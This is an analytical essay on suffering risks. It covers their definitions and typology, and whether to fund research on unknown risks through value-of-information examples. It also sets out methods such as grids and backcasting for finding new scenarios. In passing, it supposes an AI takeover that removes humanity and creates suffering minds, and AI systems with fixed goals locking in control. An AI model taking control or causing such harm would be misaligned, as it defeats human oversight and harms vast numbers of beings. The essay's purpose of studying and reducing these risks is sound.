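# Research as a way to reduce suffering risks: finding unknown risks and risk factors

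## What suffering risks are and why some may be unknown

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Concern about them developed in and around effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Members who think about the distant future have mostly worried about human extinction. Writers on s-risks add that a civilisation could survive and still turn out terribly, for example by settling other star systems and creating enormous numbers of beings, biological or artificial, whose lives are mostly misery. Several people who study s-risks also suspect that nobody has thought of the worst ones yet.

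### The definition

The usual definition of s-risks comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). Its current text defines them as risks of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the sum of each possible amount of suffering multiplied by its probability. The sum includes only "action-relevant" suffering, meaning suffering that people can do something about.

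An older definition set a fixed threshold. *S-risks* (2017), a talk by Max Daniel that the Center on Long-Term Risk published, required the suffering to be both severe and cosmic in extent, far more than Earth has seen in its history. Without the word "severe", a definition of this type would count a galaxy of flourishing people who occasionally get headaches as a catastrophe, because in a large enough population even rare and minor pains add up to more suffering than Earth has ever held.

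The relative definition is also odd, because whether an event counts as an s-risk can depend on how likely other events are. As an invented example, suppose event A would cause 100 units of suffering and has a probability of 1%, event B would cause 10,000 units and has a probability of 0.01%, and nothing else matters. Expected suffering is 1 + 1 = 2 units, and A would cause 50 times that much. If new evidence then raises the probability of B to 10%, expected suffering rises to 1,001 units. The 100 units A would cause are only about a tenth of that, so it becomes debatable whether A is still an s-risk.

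In practice, writers also tend to consider the fixed standard. Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires an s-risk to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming does not meet that test, even though the number of land animals killed for meat each year had reached about 70 billion by 2020, according to Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Writers in this field treat factory farming as a precedent because people adopted an efficient technology and it led to vast suffering that hardly anyone had wanted.

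An s-risk also differs from an existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor illustrate the difference with an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The event is an s-risk because the unhappy individuals outnumber today's human population more than a million billion times over. But they make up only one in ten billion of everyone alive, and civilisation has neither ended nor lost much of its potential. The event is therefore not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would have been better still if those individuals had been happy too.

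A painless extinction that leaves no sentient beings behind is an existential risk but not an s-risk. Some events would be both, such as a takeover of Earth by an artificial intelligence (AI) that removes humanity and then creates suffering minds for its own purposes. Daniel introduced s-risks as the subclass of existential risks that are worst in both the number of victims and the harm to each. He granted that this classification fails for anyone who thinks humanity could reach its full potential in a universe filled one quarter with suffering and three quarters with happiness.

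### Three mechanisms

Baumann sorts s-risks by how they would come about. An incidental s-risk is a side effect that arises when the most efficient way to reach a goal involves a great deal of suffering, and whoever pursues the goal is either indifferent to the suffering or unwilling to use a less efficient method. In a common example, a future civilisation or an advanced AI system might run huge numbers of detailed simulations to predict how other agents will behave. DiGiovanni explains that the detail that makes such a simulation accurate might also make the simulated creatures sentient, and that whoever runs it might leave their suffering in place to preserve the accuracy or to save effort. The example assumes that a computation can suffer, which is disputed.

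In an agential s-risk, an agent intends the harm. One example is a sadistic dictator with advanced technology and no prospect of losing power. Threats are harder to classify, because an agent might threaten to cause mass suffering to win a concession, and then carry out the threat, without valuing the suffering for its own sake. Baumann classes such threats as agential, since someone deliberately causes the harm. Daniel treats conflict as a separate route to s-risks and argues that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what people should worry about.

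Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and if similar animals lived on a great many planets, the total suffering would be astronomical. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental. He considers natural s-risks the least worrying of the three types, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear. DiGiovanni is more cautious, because the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, and the absence of visible civilisations does not show that those planets hold no sentient creatures.

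### Known and unknown s-risks

Baumann also distinguishes known s-risks, which are scenarios people can conceive of, from unknown ones, which would arise in scenarios that nobody has thought of or that nobody alive could understand. Unknown s-risks could arise through any of the three mechanisms: a process not yet invented could cause large amounts of suffering as a by-product, future agents could have a motive for cruelty that no present-day agent has, or people could discover that the universe already contains astronomical suffering in places where no one had thought to look.

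Baumann draws a comparison with the Middle Ages, when scholars "could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb". Without the physics, they could not have described the danger, let alone estimated it. People today may be just as unable to foresee the dangers of technologies in the distant future. Baumann therefore offers his own examples as informed guesses and warns that all of them together "might still account for only a small fraction of s-risks". He also sketches many scenarios briefly instead of developing one at length, because readers tend to see a vivid example as more representative than it is.

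In the "Black swans" section of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik says it is plausible that something totally unexpected will dominate future suffering, perhaps after a discovery in physics, neuroscience or philosophy.

Neither writer measures what share of s-risks is unknown, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the unknown ones have not been described. The medieval comparison supports the weaker claim that people in a given period may be unable to imagine some important mechanisms. Even this support is limited, because a scholar in 1300 could not have described nuclear fission but knew that armies destroy cities, and the nuclear bomb was a new way to do that. If unknown s-risks are similar, people may be able to foresee much about them in outline, including who would cause the suffering and why nobody would stop it, without knowing the means. Some could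 still be unfamiliar in every respect, as Baumann allows when he speaks of scenarios beyond present comprehension.

Althaus and Gloor write that the chance of at least one s-risk can be fairly high even when each scenario is improbable, and that people reliably underestimate "at least one" probabilities. Fifty independent scenarios with a 1% chance each would give 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Leaving out undescribed scenarios makes the total too low, but by an unknown amount. If the true chance of each scenario were one in a billion, the combined chance of fifty would still be almost zero.

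Baumann also separates influenceable from non-influenceable s-risks. An s-risk is influenceable if someone could in principle prevent it, however hard that would be in practice. Suffering in a part of the universe that the expansion of space has put out of reach is non-influenceable, and he considers it lamentable but not worth any effort. He mentions in a note that, on some theories of rational decision, a choice made here could still matter there if distant agents reason in similar ways. Nobody can say in advance whether an unknown s-risk is influenceable.

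A risk factor is a condition that is not itself an s-risk but makes one more likely or more severe. Lock-in occurs when the world enters a state that then persists for a very long time. This might happen if a stable world government, or an AI system with fixed goals, gained control and could not be removed. Baumann finds it plausible that s-risks are spread over a broad range of sources. DiGiovanni, however, writes that the case for focusing on worst outcomes assumes that a relatively small set of factors accounts for much of expected future suffering. Both can be right if a few conditions, such as lock-in, are risk factors for many different scenarios, including some that no one has described.

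### Who gives s-risks priority

Nearly every moral view holds that vast suffering is bad. They divide over how much its prevention should count against other aims, such as making sure that humanity survives and flourishes. DiGiovanni lists several views that favour s-risks:

- Suffering-focused ethics gives the reduction of intense suffering much more weight than the creation of happiness. In its strictest forms, which include some versions of negative utilitarianism, no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering.
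- On the view that philosophers call the Asymmetry, creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral.
- Others take no position on the value of creating lives, but hold that everyone has a duty to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for other beings.

Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally. They and many people who recognise several kinds of value can reasonably prioritise a flourishing future over reducing s-risks if they think s-risks are improbable enough. For them, which to prioritise is largely an empirical question.

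Althaus and Gloor express the disagreement through a "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness that a person thinks is needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. Preventing extinction makes a long future more likely, which is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering in that future exceeds their exchange rate. Someone who expects 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering should welcome a longer future if their rate is 10 but not if it is 1,000. Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor privately that they put the expected ratio at 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor think it is probably above one, and perhaps well above, but consider an estimate of a million far too confident for anyone who takes unknown possibilities seriously.

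People draw different conclusions from uncertainty about which moral view is correct. One argument is that preventing suffering is the safer choice, because almost every view condemns extreme suffering while views disagree about what is good. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that the safer choice is to keep humanity alive so that later generations can work out what matters and act on it. DiGiovanni counters that in many futures with s-risks, people with ordinary human values have already lost control, so later generations could not act on what they had learned.

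Estimates of likelihood differ too. Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. *‘S-risks’*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that outcomes worse than extinction are far less likely than extinction itself, and partly for this reason ranks extinction risks higher. It also acknowledges that the likelihood is hard to know because so little research exists.

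### How the research began and how large it is

Tomasik wrote his essay in December 2011 and revised it until 2019. It describes the spread of wildlife to other planets, sentient simulations, and "suffering subroutines", which are useful parts of a larger computer program that might feel pain. He put the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%, and advised people who shared his worry to bargain with supporters of colonisation rather than fight them. Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term "suffering risks".

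Their own paper came out in 2016 from the Foundational Research Institute, a research group founded in 2013 and now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. In 2017, Daniel knew of no other organisation in effective altruism that explicitly focused on s-risks. Baumann published his typology in 2018. He also co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which works on the underlying ethics as well as s-risks.

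The usual estimate is that fewer than 50 people worldwide work on suffering risks, a figure from the 80,000 Hours profile by Benjamin Hilton (2022). Staff lists from 2026 allow a rough check. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page names nine staff, six of them researchers, along with four research affiliates and eight summer fellows. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page names seven people, at least one of them part-time, and two advisers. Without the advisers, the total is 28 people. This count leaves out independent writers and anyone at a university or an AI company who works on the subject, so it is consistent with the 2022 figure but doesn't confirm it. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field of AI safety has about 1,100 full-time equivalents.

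Budgets are on the same scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a goal of $200,000, enough for three full-time-equivalent staff. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked for $400,000 after a year in which its executive director and the research director who followed him stepped down or left. The center's research that year covered malicious behaviour in language models, ways for AI systems to avoid destructive conflict, and methods for judging when an intervention is safe to attempt. None of the three was a general search for s-risks that nobody has described.

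## Deciding whether to pay for research before acting

An organisation with a few hundred thousand dollars a year for reducing s-risks can act directly, build capacity or pay for research. *How can we reduce s-risks?* (Baumann, 2021) gives examples of direct action, such as campaigning for moral concern towards animals and artificial minds, or strengthening laws against extortion. Capacity building means increasing the knowledge, people and resources available for later efforts. Research means finding out which s-risks exist and what would reduce them. Several writers want a large share of effort to go into research first. They argue that small risks add up, that many risks may still be unknown, and that early findings should cost little because so few people have looked. Even if all of these claims are true, research may not be the best use of the money.

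### Many small risks can add up

Even if each scenario is unlikely, the chance that at least one happens can be substantial, as Althaus and Gloor point out in their paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk. For example, 20 independent scenarios with a 1% chance each give about an 18% chance that at least one occurs. Dismissing scenarios one at a time as far-fetched can therefore understate the total risk. Althaus and Gloor apply the same reasoning to a powerful AI system without compassion. Such a system might have many possible ways to advance its goals, and a single one that involved vast suffering would be enough.

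Althaus and Gloor cite experiments from 1993 by the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter as evidence that people underestimate such totals. Most people in the experiments judged a group of possibilities to be less likely than one of its members, a mistake called the "disjunction fallacy". An example would be thinking that rain on Tuesday is more likely than rain at some point in the week. Robyn Dawes and Reid Hastie later suggested that people start from the low probability of a single component and don't adjust far enough upwards. People also give low probabilities to events they find hard to imagine, which lowers their estimate of the total further.

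However, the 18% figure holds only if the 20 scenarios are independent. If they were fully correlated, so that either all or none happened, the chance of at least one would be 1%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that none of the scenarios can happen without a lock-in, that a lock-in has a 5% chance, and that each scenario then has an independent 20% chance. Each still has an overall probability of 1%, but the chance of at least one is now just under 5%. Adding more scenarios of this kind cannot raise it above 5%.

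A long list of scenarios is therefore weak evidence of a large total risk, especially since anyone can lengthen it by splitting one scenario into ten. Finding out how the scenarios depend on each other may be worth more than adding another to the list. If there are 20 independent scenarios, completely preventing one lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point. But if they share a condition, discovering it and finding a way to prevent it could deal with all 20.

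### How much of the risk may be unknown

The closest available estimates of unknown risk concern existential risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, or roughly 17%. According to *Critical Review of The Precipice*, about ten of those percentage points come from AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, three from engineered pandemics, and most of the rest from unforeseen and "other" risks of human origin. Ord gave the unforeseen risks alone a chance of 1 in 30 (Aird 2020, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*), which is about a fifth of the total and some 33 times his figure for either nuclear war or climate change.

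An earlier report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), put the chance of a catastrophe from "unknown consequences" at 0.1% over a century. It gave 0.01% for synthetic biology and a range of 0 to 10% for AI. Both sources rank unknown risks above most of the known ones, but their estimates of them differ by a factor of more than 30. Ord warned that each of his numbers could easily be three times too high or too low, and Aird found even that margin surprisingly narrow. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the stronger criticism that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to be useful to governments. Forecasters have even less evidence for estimating risks that nobody has described.

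Some support for high estimates comes from history. Ord points out that scientists in 1930 would have missed most of the risks in his book. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, and genetic engineering and the computer came later still. People can also recognise a risk long after the technology behind it exists. The United States had nuclear weapons in 1945, but researchers did not describe nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, until the early 1980s. The most recently recognised risks also tend to get the highest estimates, and if that trend continues, the worst risks are still to be discovered.

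The trend may partly reflect ignorance, though. Humans have survived about 2,000 centuries without an asteroid impact wiping them out, which lowers estimates of that risk. There is no comparable record to lower the estimates for engineered viruses or advanced AI. A sceptic might add that if unforeseen dangers had a 3% chance of ending civilisation this century, there should have been many smaller disasters of unforeseen kinds. This objection is weaker for dangers from technologies that don't exist yet, because they can't have caused any disasters so far.

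None of these figures apply to s-risks, because they also cover extinction and permanent collapse without astronomical suffering. But they show that people who have tried to survey a whole class of risks thought it a mistake to give unknown risks zero weight.

Even if unknown risks make up a large share of the total, searching for new scenarios is not necessarily the best response. Researchers might have found nuclear winter earlier, because the weapons already existed. Attempts to foresee dangers that depend on future science have a mixed record. Scientists were discussing artificial intelligence and its risks by the 1950s, long before anyone could build a dangerous system, but a committee in 1930 could not have described a fission bomb in any detail. Aird suggests that the best responses to unforeseen risks include research on global priorities, but also better decision-making in institutions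 and building the effective altruism movement, which are not mainly research. Aird's reason is that all three would help people identify, handle or rule out a wide range of dangers.

### Neglect and cheap findings

Althaus and Gloor think the neglect of s-risks has psychological causes. They cite a 2007 study on optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance and severity of bad ones. Thinking about vast suffering every day is also demotivating and can lead to depression, whereas people who work towards a utopia have something to look forward to. Preventing extinction also appeals to self-interest, since it might save one's own life and family. The victims of an s-risk may live in the distant future and have small or unfamiliar minds that evoke little empathy. Althaus and Gloor add that aversion and ignorance reinforce each other, because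 people who avoid a subject don't learn the reasons for taking it seriously.

If people have stayed away for these reasons, and not because they looked and found nothing, the easiest discoveries should still be available. Suppose that returns to research are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of progress. The progress one more person adds is then inversely proportional to the number already there. A newcomer to the two main s-risk organisations, which have 28 people, would therefore add about 39 times as much progress as a newcomer to AI safety, which has about 1,100. This comparison assumes that the two problems are equally important and equally easy to make progress on, and the second assumption is doubtful for s-risks.

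Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, gives two further reasons for caution. People can also be biased towards pessimism, and he considers it unclear which way their errors run overall. He also argues that estimates of how neglected s-risks are should count future work as well as present work. If many capable people will study s-risks in 2060, some of what a researcher could discover today would be discovered later anyway. An early finding could still matter a great deal if it determines what those later people study, or if it comes in time for an irreversible decision.

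### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone makes it after learning something. Suppose a funder can pay for intervention A or intervention B, and the world is in one of two states. In state 1, which the funder gives a probability of 0.6, A averts 8 units of harm. In state 2, A adds 4 units. B averts 2 units in either state.

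If the funder acts now, A is the better choice, because it averts an expected 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.2 units and B averts 2. A funder who could first learn the state for certain would choose A in state 1 and B in state 2, averting an expected 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 5.6 − 3.2 = 2.4 units.

Now suppose the only available study is right 75% of the time, whichever state the world is in. It will indicate state 1 with a probability of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. That result would raise the probability of state 1 to about 0.82, and the funder would stay with A. The study will indicate state 2 with a probability of 0.45, and that result would lower the probability of state 1 to one third. A would then be expected to do as much harm as good, so the funder would switch to B. Across both results, the funder expects to avert 4.1 units, 0.9 more than by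 acting now. If an intervention's benefit is proportional to the money spent on it, the study is worth buying as long as it costs less than 22% of the budget, because 78% of 4.1 is 3.2.

A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here. If it pointed to state 2, the probability of state 1 would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, at which point A and B are each expected to avert 2 units. No result could make B better than A, so the funder may as well choose A without paying for the study.

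| What the funder learns before choosing | Expected harm averted | Highest price worth paying, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | – |
| One study that is right 60% of the time | 3.2 | 0% |
| Two independent studies, each right 60% of the time | 3.49 | 8% |
| One study that is right 75% of the time | 4.1 | 22% |
| Two independent studies, each right 75% of the time | 4.33 | 26% |
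| The true state | 5.6 | 43% |

A single 60% study changes no decision, which is a common complaint about s-risk research. But two such studies together are worth up to 8% of the budget, because if both point to state 2, the probability of state 1 drops to 0.4 and B becomes the better choice. Someone who judges weak studies one at a time could therefore reject a programme that was worth its cost. With the better study, a second one adds only a quarter as much value as the first. In either case, the funder can list in advance which results would change the choice, and be suspicious of a study if none would.

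The philosopher Amanda Askell (2017) uses similar reasoning in *The Moral Value of Information* to defend interventions with little evidence behind them. Her central idea is resilience, or how stable a person expects a probability to be when new evidence comes in. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and someone who has flipped it a million times and seen heads about half the time should both give heads a probability of 50%. Five heads in a row should make the first person suspect a bias but barely affect the second. Information is usually worth more where resilience is low, because it is more likely to change a decision.

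Askell (2019), in *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information*, concludes that when two interventions have equal expected value, people should prefer the one with less evidence, because they can learn more by investing in it. In one of her examples, doctors can give a new drug that has been through one trial and is equally likely to extend life by two years or by ten, so they expect six. The older drugs are well tested and reliably give an average of five. A further trial would cost $5,000 and show whether the new drug gives two years or ten. If it gave two, the doctors would go back to an older drug, so the trial would raise the expected average from 6 years to 7.5. She says the trial is the better investment if there are more than 2,000 future patients, but her own figures put the threshold at 200. At $100 per treatment, the $5,000 could otherwise buy 50 treatments with the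 new drug, or 300 years of life, and the trial would add the same 300 years across 200 patients.

Estimates of what would reduce s-risks have very low resilience, and the benefit of a correct answer might last a very long time. On Askell's account, both facts raise the value of information. But her doctors can run a trial and count the years that patients live, whereas nobody can run a trial on events that may lie centuries ahead. An estimate can have low resilience, so that good evidence would change it, even when the evidence people can obtain is too weak to change it. S-risk research may often resemble the 60% study more than the 75% one.

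### A state that nobody had listed

The calculation needs a list of states, a probability for each, and the effect of each intervention in each state. If a researcher discovers a third state that nobody had listed, the funder could not have included that discovery in its estimate of the study's value, because it had no number for that state beforehand.

The funder could add a third state to the example, called "something else", give it a probability of 0.1, and scale the other two down to 0.54 and 0.36. If neither intervention has any effect in the new state, A still has the higher expected value, at 2.88 units compared with 1.8 for B. But if A would add more than 10.8 units of harm there, B is the better choice. The funder can't estimate that harm without knowing what the state is. To calculate the value of information, the funder would also have to list the possible results of the research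 in advance, along with the best response to each. This is impossible for a discovery, because anyone who could write down the result would already have made it. The research might also lead to a new intervention that is better than both A and B.

For these reasons the formula can undervalue exploratory research, but we can't assume that the value it leaves out is large. A funder could instead check how often a year of searching has found something that changed where money went. If one search in twenty led to a plan twice as good, a search would be worth up to about 5% of the budget. But the field is so small and young that this track record would contain only a handful of cases, and the people best placed to judge them would mostly be the researchers themselves.

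### Research, direct action and capacity building

Magnus Vinding's *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* gives the fullest defence of research over action. He uses "research" broadly, to include reading what others have found and thinking about one's values. He begins with the case against his own view. People who act, he says, learn practical lessons that theorists miss, get clearer feedback and find it easier to stay motivated. Some problems, such as factory farming, are so obviously bad that nobody needs another study before trying to reduce them. He also concedes that a preference for research may be a rationalisation, since research is more comfortable than work such as running a street stall.

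Vinding replies that altruists most lack knowledge of where to direct their effort. Someone who wants to reduce suffering might start with human poverty, but change priorities after learning how many animals live on factory farms, again after noticing that wild animals are far more numerous, and again after considering that future suffering could exceed all of these. A further consideration can also show that an apparently good action is harmful, and Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, notes that measures against one risk may increase another. Vinding accepts that people may be biased towards passivity but thinks they are also biased towards action, partly because visible action signals that a person cares. He suggests that direct action might get 20 to 25% of resources for now, perhaps more, though he gives no calculation for that share.

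Vinding recommends that an individual spend a year researching values, a year on causes and a year on interventions, which comes to less than a tenth of a 40-year career. He argues that even people who leave research to specialists have to read enough to judge which specialists to trust. Others say that humanity should first secure a "long reflection", a period of safety in which to work out its values. Vinding doubts that such a period will come, and fears that people with bad values could take control of it if it did.

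His argument is strongest where an action might backfire. It is weaker for projects that do some good in almost any circumstances, such as Baumann's examples of improving the political system and reducing malevolence. When the safe option is better, there is less to gain from finding out when the risky one works. Suppose that B in the invented example averted 5 units in either state instead of 2. The funder would then choose B by default, and the 75% study would be worth at most 8% of the budget instead of 22%. One point in favor of research is that direct action mostly loses its usual advantage, clear feedback, when it targets s-risks. Campaigners can see whether a law passes, but they can't see whether it prevents suffering in the year 2400.

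Baumann argues that capacity building should be a main priority because so much about the future is uncertain. He writes that perhaps the most important thing people can do now is to make sure that compassionate people in the future are in a better position to reduce suffering. He counts knowledge as part of capacity, alongside a stable community, contacts and healthy social norms. Research and capacity building therefore overlap, and a research programme that trains people builds capacity even if its findings turn out to be wrong. 80,000 Hours says that most current work on s-risks is either research or movement-building, and advises people to understand the area well before they pursue substantive goals.

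People can redirect general capacity towards a danger nobody foresaw, whereas a report on one scenario may be useless if that scenario never arises. But a movement that grows before its members know what to do may commit itself to a bad plan, and its direction becomes harder to change as it gets larger. Askell admitted that her call for more research was "somewhat self-serving". The same caution applies whenever researchers recommend research or movement-builders recommend a larger movement.

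### If s-risks are very unlikely

The most serious objection is that none of this matters much if s-risks are improbable. 80,000 Hours considers them much less likely than extinction. It suggests that there may be strong incentives to prevent them, and that agents generally seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a related argument in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Future agents will probably value some things that people today value or are indifferent to. It would be a strange coincidence if they valued exactly what people today consider terrible. If they are powerful enough to get what they want, the future should be good on balance.

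The weak point is that suffering can arise without anybody wanting it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves say that most expected future disvalue plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents. They also built a rough model of a civilisation like ours spreading through space with its farm animals and wildlife. The result was positive when they weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. They warn that they may be missing crucial considerations, just as people in the past might not have considered the moral relevance of animals. Because the result can change from positive to negative with one modelling choice, it is a weak basis for ruling out further research.

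A low probability still limits how much research is worth. Suppose someone puts the chance of an s-risk at 0.1% and would change priorities only if it were at least 1%. They can't consistently expect a study to raise their estimate on average, because if they did, they should raise it now. For the average to stay at 0.1%, the chance that the study lifts the estimate to 1% or more can be at most one in ten. That may justify a cheap study, but it would not justify an expensive programme unless the benefit of changing course were very large.

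Defenders of s-risk research usually answer that the benefit would be very large, because an s-risk could be many orders of magnitude worse than anything so far. Baumann accepts this but thinks taking expected values seriously is hard to separate from Pascalian reasoning, in which enormous stakes make a tiny probability dominate every decision. He also acknowledges that s-risks may be much harder to reduce than smaller harms. He favours a moderate focus on worst cases and considers further work on s-risks valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

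Some researchers who don't put suffering first also question whether preventing extinction should be the dominant priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people can influence the long-term future in many ways besides reducing existential risk. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would gain 2% of the best feasible future's value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. *Better Futures* concludes that better estimates of these numbers would be highly valuable for setting priorities. But a future can fall far short of the best feasible one without containing vast suffering, so this supports research on the quality of the future in general, of which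 s-risks are one part.

80,000 Hours thinks research on how to reduce s-risks might be particularly important, and does not treat low probability as a reason to stop investigating them.

### When waiting is costly

A study takes time as well as money. Suppose the funder in the invented example waits for the result before acting, and a lock-in during the wait would make both interventions useless. If the study is free and right 75% of the time, the funder should wait only if the chance of lock-in during the study is below 22%. If the study costs a tenth of the budget, the limit falls to about 13%. At a 5% annual chance of lock-in, the chance of lock-in during a three-year study is 14%, so the funder would do slightly better to choose A at once than to wait for the paid study.

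Timing affects Vinding's advice too. Three years of study is a small part of a 40-year career, but it is 30% of the time available to someone who expects the important decisions to be over in ten years. Baumann makes a similar point about moral advocacy, which people can leave to their successors only if no lock-in of values or other pivotal event is coming soon. In that case, they might even save and invest their money until better opportunities appear, an option Baumann calls particularly robust.

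An approaching lock-in also makes mistakes worse, because the effects of a harmful action taken just before it might become permanent. A funder then has more reason to do research first, but less time for it. The funder can ease this conflict by paying for robust projects like B immediately, starting the study at the same time, and holding back the money for risky projects like A.

In a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, Ord considered which kinds of work on existential risk are most valuable early on. The further away a danger is, the more likely people are to misjudge what will help against it, which favours waiting. But a large effort is hard to redirect, so people should choose its direction early. Starting early on building skills and growing the field also gives these efforts longer to have an effect. He recommended more work on direction, skills and growth over the following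 decade. When that decade ended in 2024, the s-risk field was still very small. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord now argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world. He advises people to take that uncertainty seriously in their own plans and in the portfolio of work they carry out together. For s-risks, such a portfolio could include short studies that would be useful even if lock-in came soon, and slower research and training that would be useful only if it came late.

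## Searching for scenarios that nobody has described

To find an unknown s-risk, a researcher has to think of something nobody else has thought of. Waiting for inspiration is unreliable, and people in several fields have developed procedures that help. One person can fill in a grid, or work backwards from a terrible outcome, in an afternoon. A horizon scan, which pools suggestions from a few dozen experts, takes months. Language models produce hundreds of suggestions in minutes, but many are alike.

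### Filling in a grid

Baumann sorts s-risks by mechanism (incidental, agential or natural) and separately by victim (humans, animals or artificial minds). Combining the two gives a grid of nine cells. A researcher can then go through the cells, ask what could fill each one, and write one sentence for each answer, including the poor ones. This produces a list of rough scenarios and a note of which cells stayed empty.

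The table mixes Baumann's examples with invented ones. His are mostly about animals and artificial minds, because he thinks people are more likely to neglect risks to them than risks to humans.

| Mechanism | Humans | Animals | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | A space economy that depends on forced labour | Factory farming on a far larger scale | Simulations that suffer while they help to predict other agents |
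| Agential | A dictatorship that punishes its enemies without end | Sadists who breed animals in order to hurt them | Simulated enemies whom a regime tortures out of hatred |
| Natural | A painful, incurable disease in a vastly larger population | Wild animals on many planets | (empty) |

If a cell is too easy to fill, the researcher can divide it. For example, Baumann divides incidental s-risks by the purpose of the activity that causes suffering as a by-product, which might be cheap production, gathering information or entertainment. Combining entertainment with artificial minds leads to his scenario of violent games whose characters can feel pain.

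The empty cell, natural s-risks to artificial minds, may be possible even though somebody has to make such minds and a natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. The makers can die or lose control, so the researcher can ask how artificial minds might go on suffering with nobody in charge. Wild animals already suffer this way. They evolved to feel pain, which helps them avoid injury, and most species produce far more young than can survive. Anything that copies itself with small errors and competes for resources can evolve, so machines could end up in the same position.

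A first statement of the scenario might be that a civilisation builds mining machines that copy themselves, and then dies out. Over millions of years the machines spread between star systems and evolve into a kind of wildlife, in which most individuals feel pain and soon perish. For this to happen, six things have to be true:

1. Someone builds machines that can copy themselves without help.
2. The copies differ slightly, and later copies inherit the differences.
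3. The makers die out, lose interest or can no longer stop the machines.
4. Competition favours machines that respond to damage with something like pain.
5. Machines of this kind can be sentient.
6. They spread far enough for the suffering to exceed anything in Earth's history.

Writing out the preconditions makes the scenario easier to criticise. The fourth is doubtful, because a machine might avoid damage just as well without feeling anything, and the fifth depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Engineers could prevent the second by giving the machines strong enough error correction, because the copies would then stay identical and nothing would evolve.

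People have worried for decades about runaway self-copying machines, often under the name "grey goo", so the scenario is not wholly new. The researcher would need to search the literature before claiming that the part about suffering is new. The scenario also fits its cell badly. Machines that humans build belong in the incidental row, by the rule Baumann applies to wildlife that humans carry to other planets. Only the machines of some extinct alien civilisation would count as natural. The poor fit hardly matters if the cell is meant to prompt a question.

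A more serious weakness is that a grid can vary only the factors in its rows and columns. A brain grown from human cells and wired to a computer, for example, is partly human and partly artificial, so a researcher who checks the grid one box at a time could easily overlook it.

### Working backwards from the outcome

The grid starts with causes, but researchers can also start with an outcome and ask what must have come before it, which futurists call backcasting. Engineers do something similar when they draw a fault tree for a reactor accident. They put the accident at the top, list the failures that would jointly produce it, and then list the ways each failure could arise.

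Suppose that in some distant century a trillion beings live in constant pain. This requires that the beings exist, that something keeps them in pain, and that nobody ends it. The pain might continue because nobody notices it, nobody cares, the people who care have no power, or the people in power want it to.

The researcher then follows each branch. For the branch in which nobody notices the suffering, the researcher asks who would create a trillion beings without realising that they suffer. One answer is a company that runs a trillion copies of a useful program and thinks it is just a tool. That would require cheap copying, and either no reliable test for sentience or no willingness to use one. Software is already cheap to copy, and there is no accepted test for whether a program can suffer, so the researcher has traced this branch back to present conditions and can stop.

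It has also produced a scenario very close to the "suffering subroutines" that Tomasik described in 2011. Such rediscoveries are common and give a mild reason to trust the method. The conditions it identifies can be useful even when the scenario is already known, because a condition such as "nobody can tell that they suffer" would also matter in scenarios whose mechanism is still unknown.

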